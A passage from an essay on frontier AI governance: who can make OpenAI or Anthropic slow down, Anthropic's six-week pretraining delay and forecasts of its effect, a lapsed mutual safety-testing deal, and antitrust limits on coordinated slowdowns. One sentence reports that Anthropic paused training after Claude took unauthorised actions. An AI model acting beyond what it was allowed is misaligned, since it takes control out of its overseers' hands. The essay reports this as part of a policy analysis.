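| The OpenAI Foundation | Replace the company's directors; its safety committee can stop a release | Most of its directors have also been the company's, and its wealth is in OpenAI shares |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect directors who would order a delay | The co-founders and staff may together be able to overrule it |
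| Amazon and Google, as investors in Anthropic | Persuade, or refuse further money or compute | They have no ordinary votes, and they profit from Anthropic's growth |

Founders have the most power to decide whether their company slows down. If Musk wanted to train Grok 5 quickly, he would win the vote even if every other SpaceX shareholder thought it unsafe. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are better placed to act against a chief executive's wishes, because their formal purpose is not to make money. Neither is known to have forced a developer to delay a model.

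An investor that also supplies a developer's compute could slow the developer even if it had no votes, but its motives would be suspect. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease of the Colossus chips on safety grounds, for example, it would also weaken a competitor and free the chips to train Grok.

### The pressure to keep going

Compute commitments discourage a developer from halting sales much more than from postponing a training run. Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and it must pay Amazon and Google their minimums even if it leaves the capacity unused. Postponing a training run does not waste that money if the chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments instead. Withdrawing Claude from sale would be far more expensive, since Anthropic's revenue in the third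 quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. The contracts therefore mainly give Anthropic a reason to keep selling and growing, which eventually requires better models but not by a particular month.

Investors' expectations matter most to a developer that needs more of their money. OpenAI still loses a lot of money and has told investors to expect its sales to triple in 2027. If it held back a major model for six months, its current shareholders could not outvote the foundation, but new investors might refuse to invest. Anthropic is close to breaking even and has plenty of cash from its listing, so it can go much longer without meeting its shareholders' expectations.

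### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

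Anthropic had already paused some training earlier in the year, after Claude took unauthorised actions. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable delays that outsiders could verify.

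Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, since six weeks is about a third of Anthropic's four-month lead over OpenAI in November.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), which presents the estimate, notes that the figure is probably slightly too low and that research continues during the delay. When the training run starts in January, Anthropic will be able to use what its researchers have learned since November.

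Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Forecasters expect the delay to matter more if developers keep it up while AI automates more research.

| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
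| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | Lifland | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its figures do not independently support Lifland's. Both sets of estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research. They also leave out the main benefit Anthropic claimed for the pretraining delay, which is more time to secure a model's weights. Six more weeks could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later.

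Some people doubted that the delay was real. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has not published enough about its training schedule to settle the question.

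Anthropic's ownership made the decision to delay easier, because public shareholders, Amazon and Google could not have stopped it. But there is no evidence that the trust asked for the delay, and a founder with firm voting control, such as Zuckerberg, could have made the same choice without a trust. Anthropic's ample cash probably mattered as much as its share classes.

### The testing agreement that lapsed

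In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems, including misalignment and a tendency to make things up. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that both companies published accounts of the work. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that in early 2026 the two companies discussed making such tests a legal obligation.

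Under the proposed terms, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have tested the other's commercial models through an API, without access to unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep data from the tests, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Lawyers were working on contracts when the companies abandoned the plan.

Nobody has published the reason that OpenAI and Anthropic did not agree to test each other's models. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests that they feared revealing trade secrets or letting a rival train models on their models' answers. This is less likely because the terms covered commercial models, which any paying customer can already question. Ehsan's other suggestion, legal liability, is more plausible. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw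 and OpenAI ignored it, anyone later harmed by the flaw could use the warning in court. Musk made the same point when he proposed a similar scheme, saying the liability would be "enormous".

Amazon and Microsoft own shares in both companies and would gain if neither suffered a serious accident. If having shareholders in common made it much easier for companies to cooperate on safety, this agreement should have been one of the easier ones to complete. But neither investor has enough votes to force an agreement, and there is no report that either tried to save this one.

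### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a much larger promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the race model's terms, OpenAI was promising to reduce its enmity towards a careful rival to zero, which would remove its reason to cut corners.

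OpenAI's current ownership would allow this, because the foundation controls the board and the directors must ignore profit on safety questions. Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon could object but not stop it.

Keeping the promise would be extremely expensive, though. Much of the foundation's wealth would disappear if OpenAI stopped competing. The staff would lose a lot of money too, and they have defeated the directors before. OpenAI has also committed to pay Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle roughly $690 billion for compute. If those suppliers agreed, OpenAI might be able to let the rival use some of that capacity, but it would still owe the money.

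The wording also leaves OpenAI room to avoid acting. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious, whether it was close to AGI and whether OpenAI was behind. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate in late 2026, but OpenAI could reasonably answer that it is only months behind and has as good a chance of reaching AGI first. OpenAI is not known to have ever invoked the promise. The charter is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do now, because it dates from a time when OpenAI had no investors who might object.

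### Whether competition law prevents cooperation

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing to be careful. Competition authorities exist partly to stop rivals from merging or agreeing to compete less. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

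Amodei acknowledged the problem in a September 2026 essay that called on the industry to slow down. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let developers discuss certain safety questions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

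Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and so gave paying customers less for their money, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They have no leaked documents and rely almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. That argument could discourage cooperation even if the case fails, because executives may conclude that it is dangerous to ask publicly whether a safety measure is legal.

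A good motive would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court would not accept that competition itself was dangerous. A court could reject a general pact to release better models more slowly for the same reason. Using a common shareholder such as Amazon as a go-between wouldn't remove the legal risk, because competitors can also break the law by coordinating through a third party.

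Narrower agreements carry much less legal risk. American authorities stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break competition law, and Congress has limited the damages for joint research ventures that register with the government. Testing a rival's model for dangerous flaws restricts neither company's prices nor its release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's models openly in 2025, so competition law does not convincingly explain why their later agreement lapsed.

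The law matters even less when a company acts alone, since section 1 applies only to agreements, so Anthropic needed no waiver for its six-week delay. Competition law is a serious obstacle mainly to a joint slowdown, in which each developer waits because the others have promised to. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring every developer to wait the same length of time, because companies that each obey a law have not made an agreement with each other.
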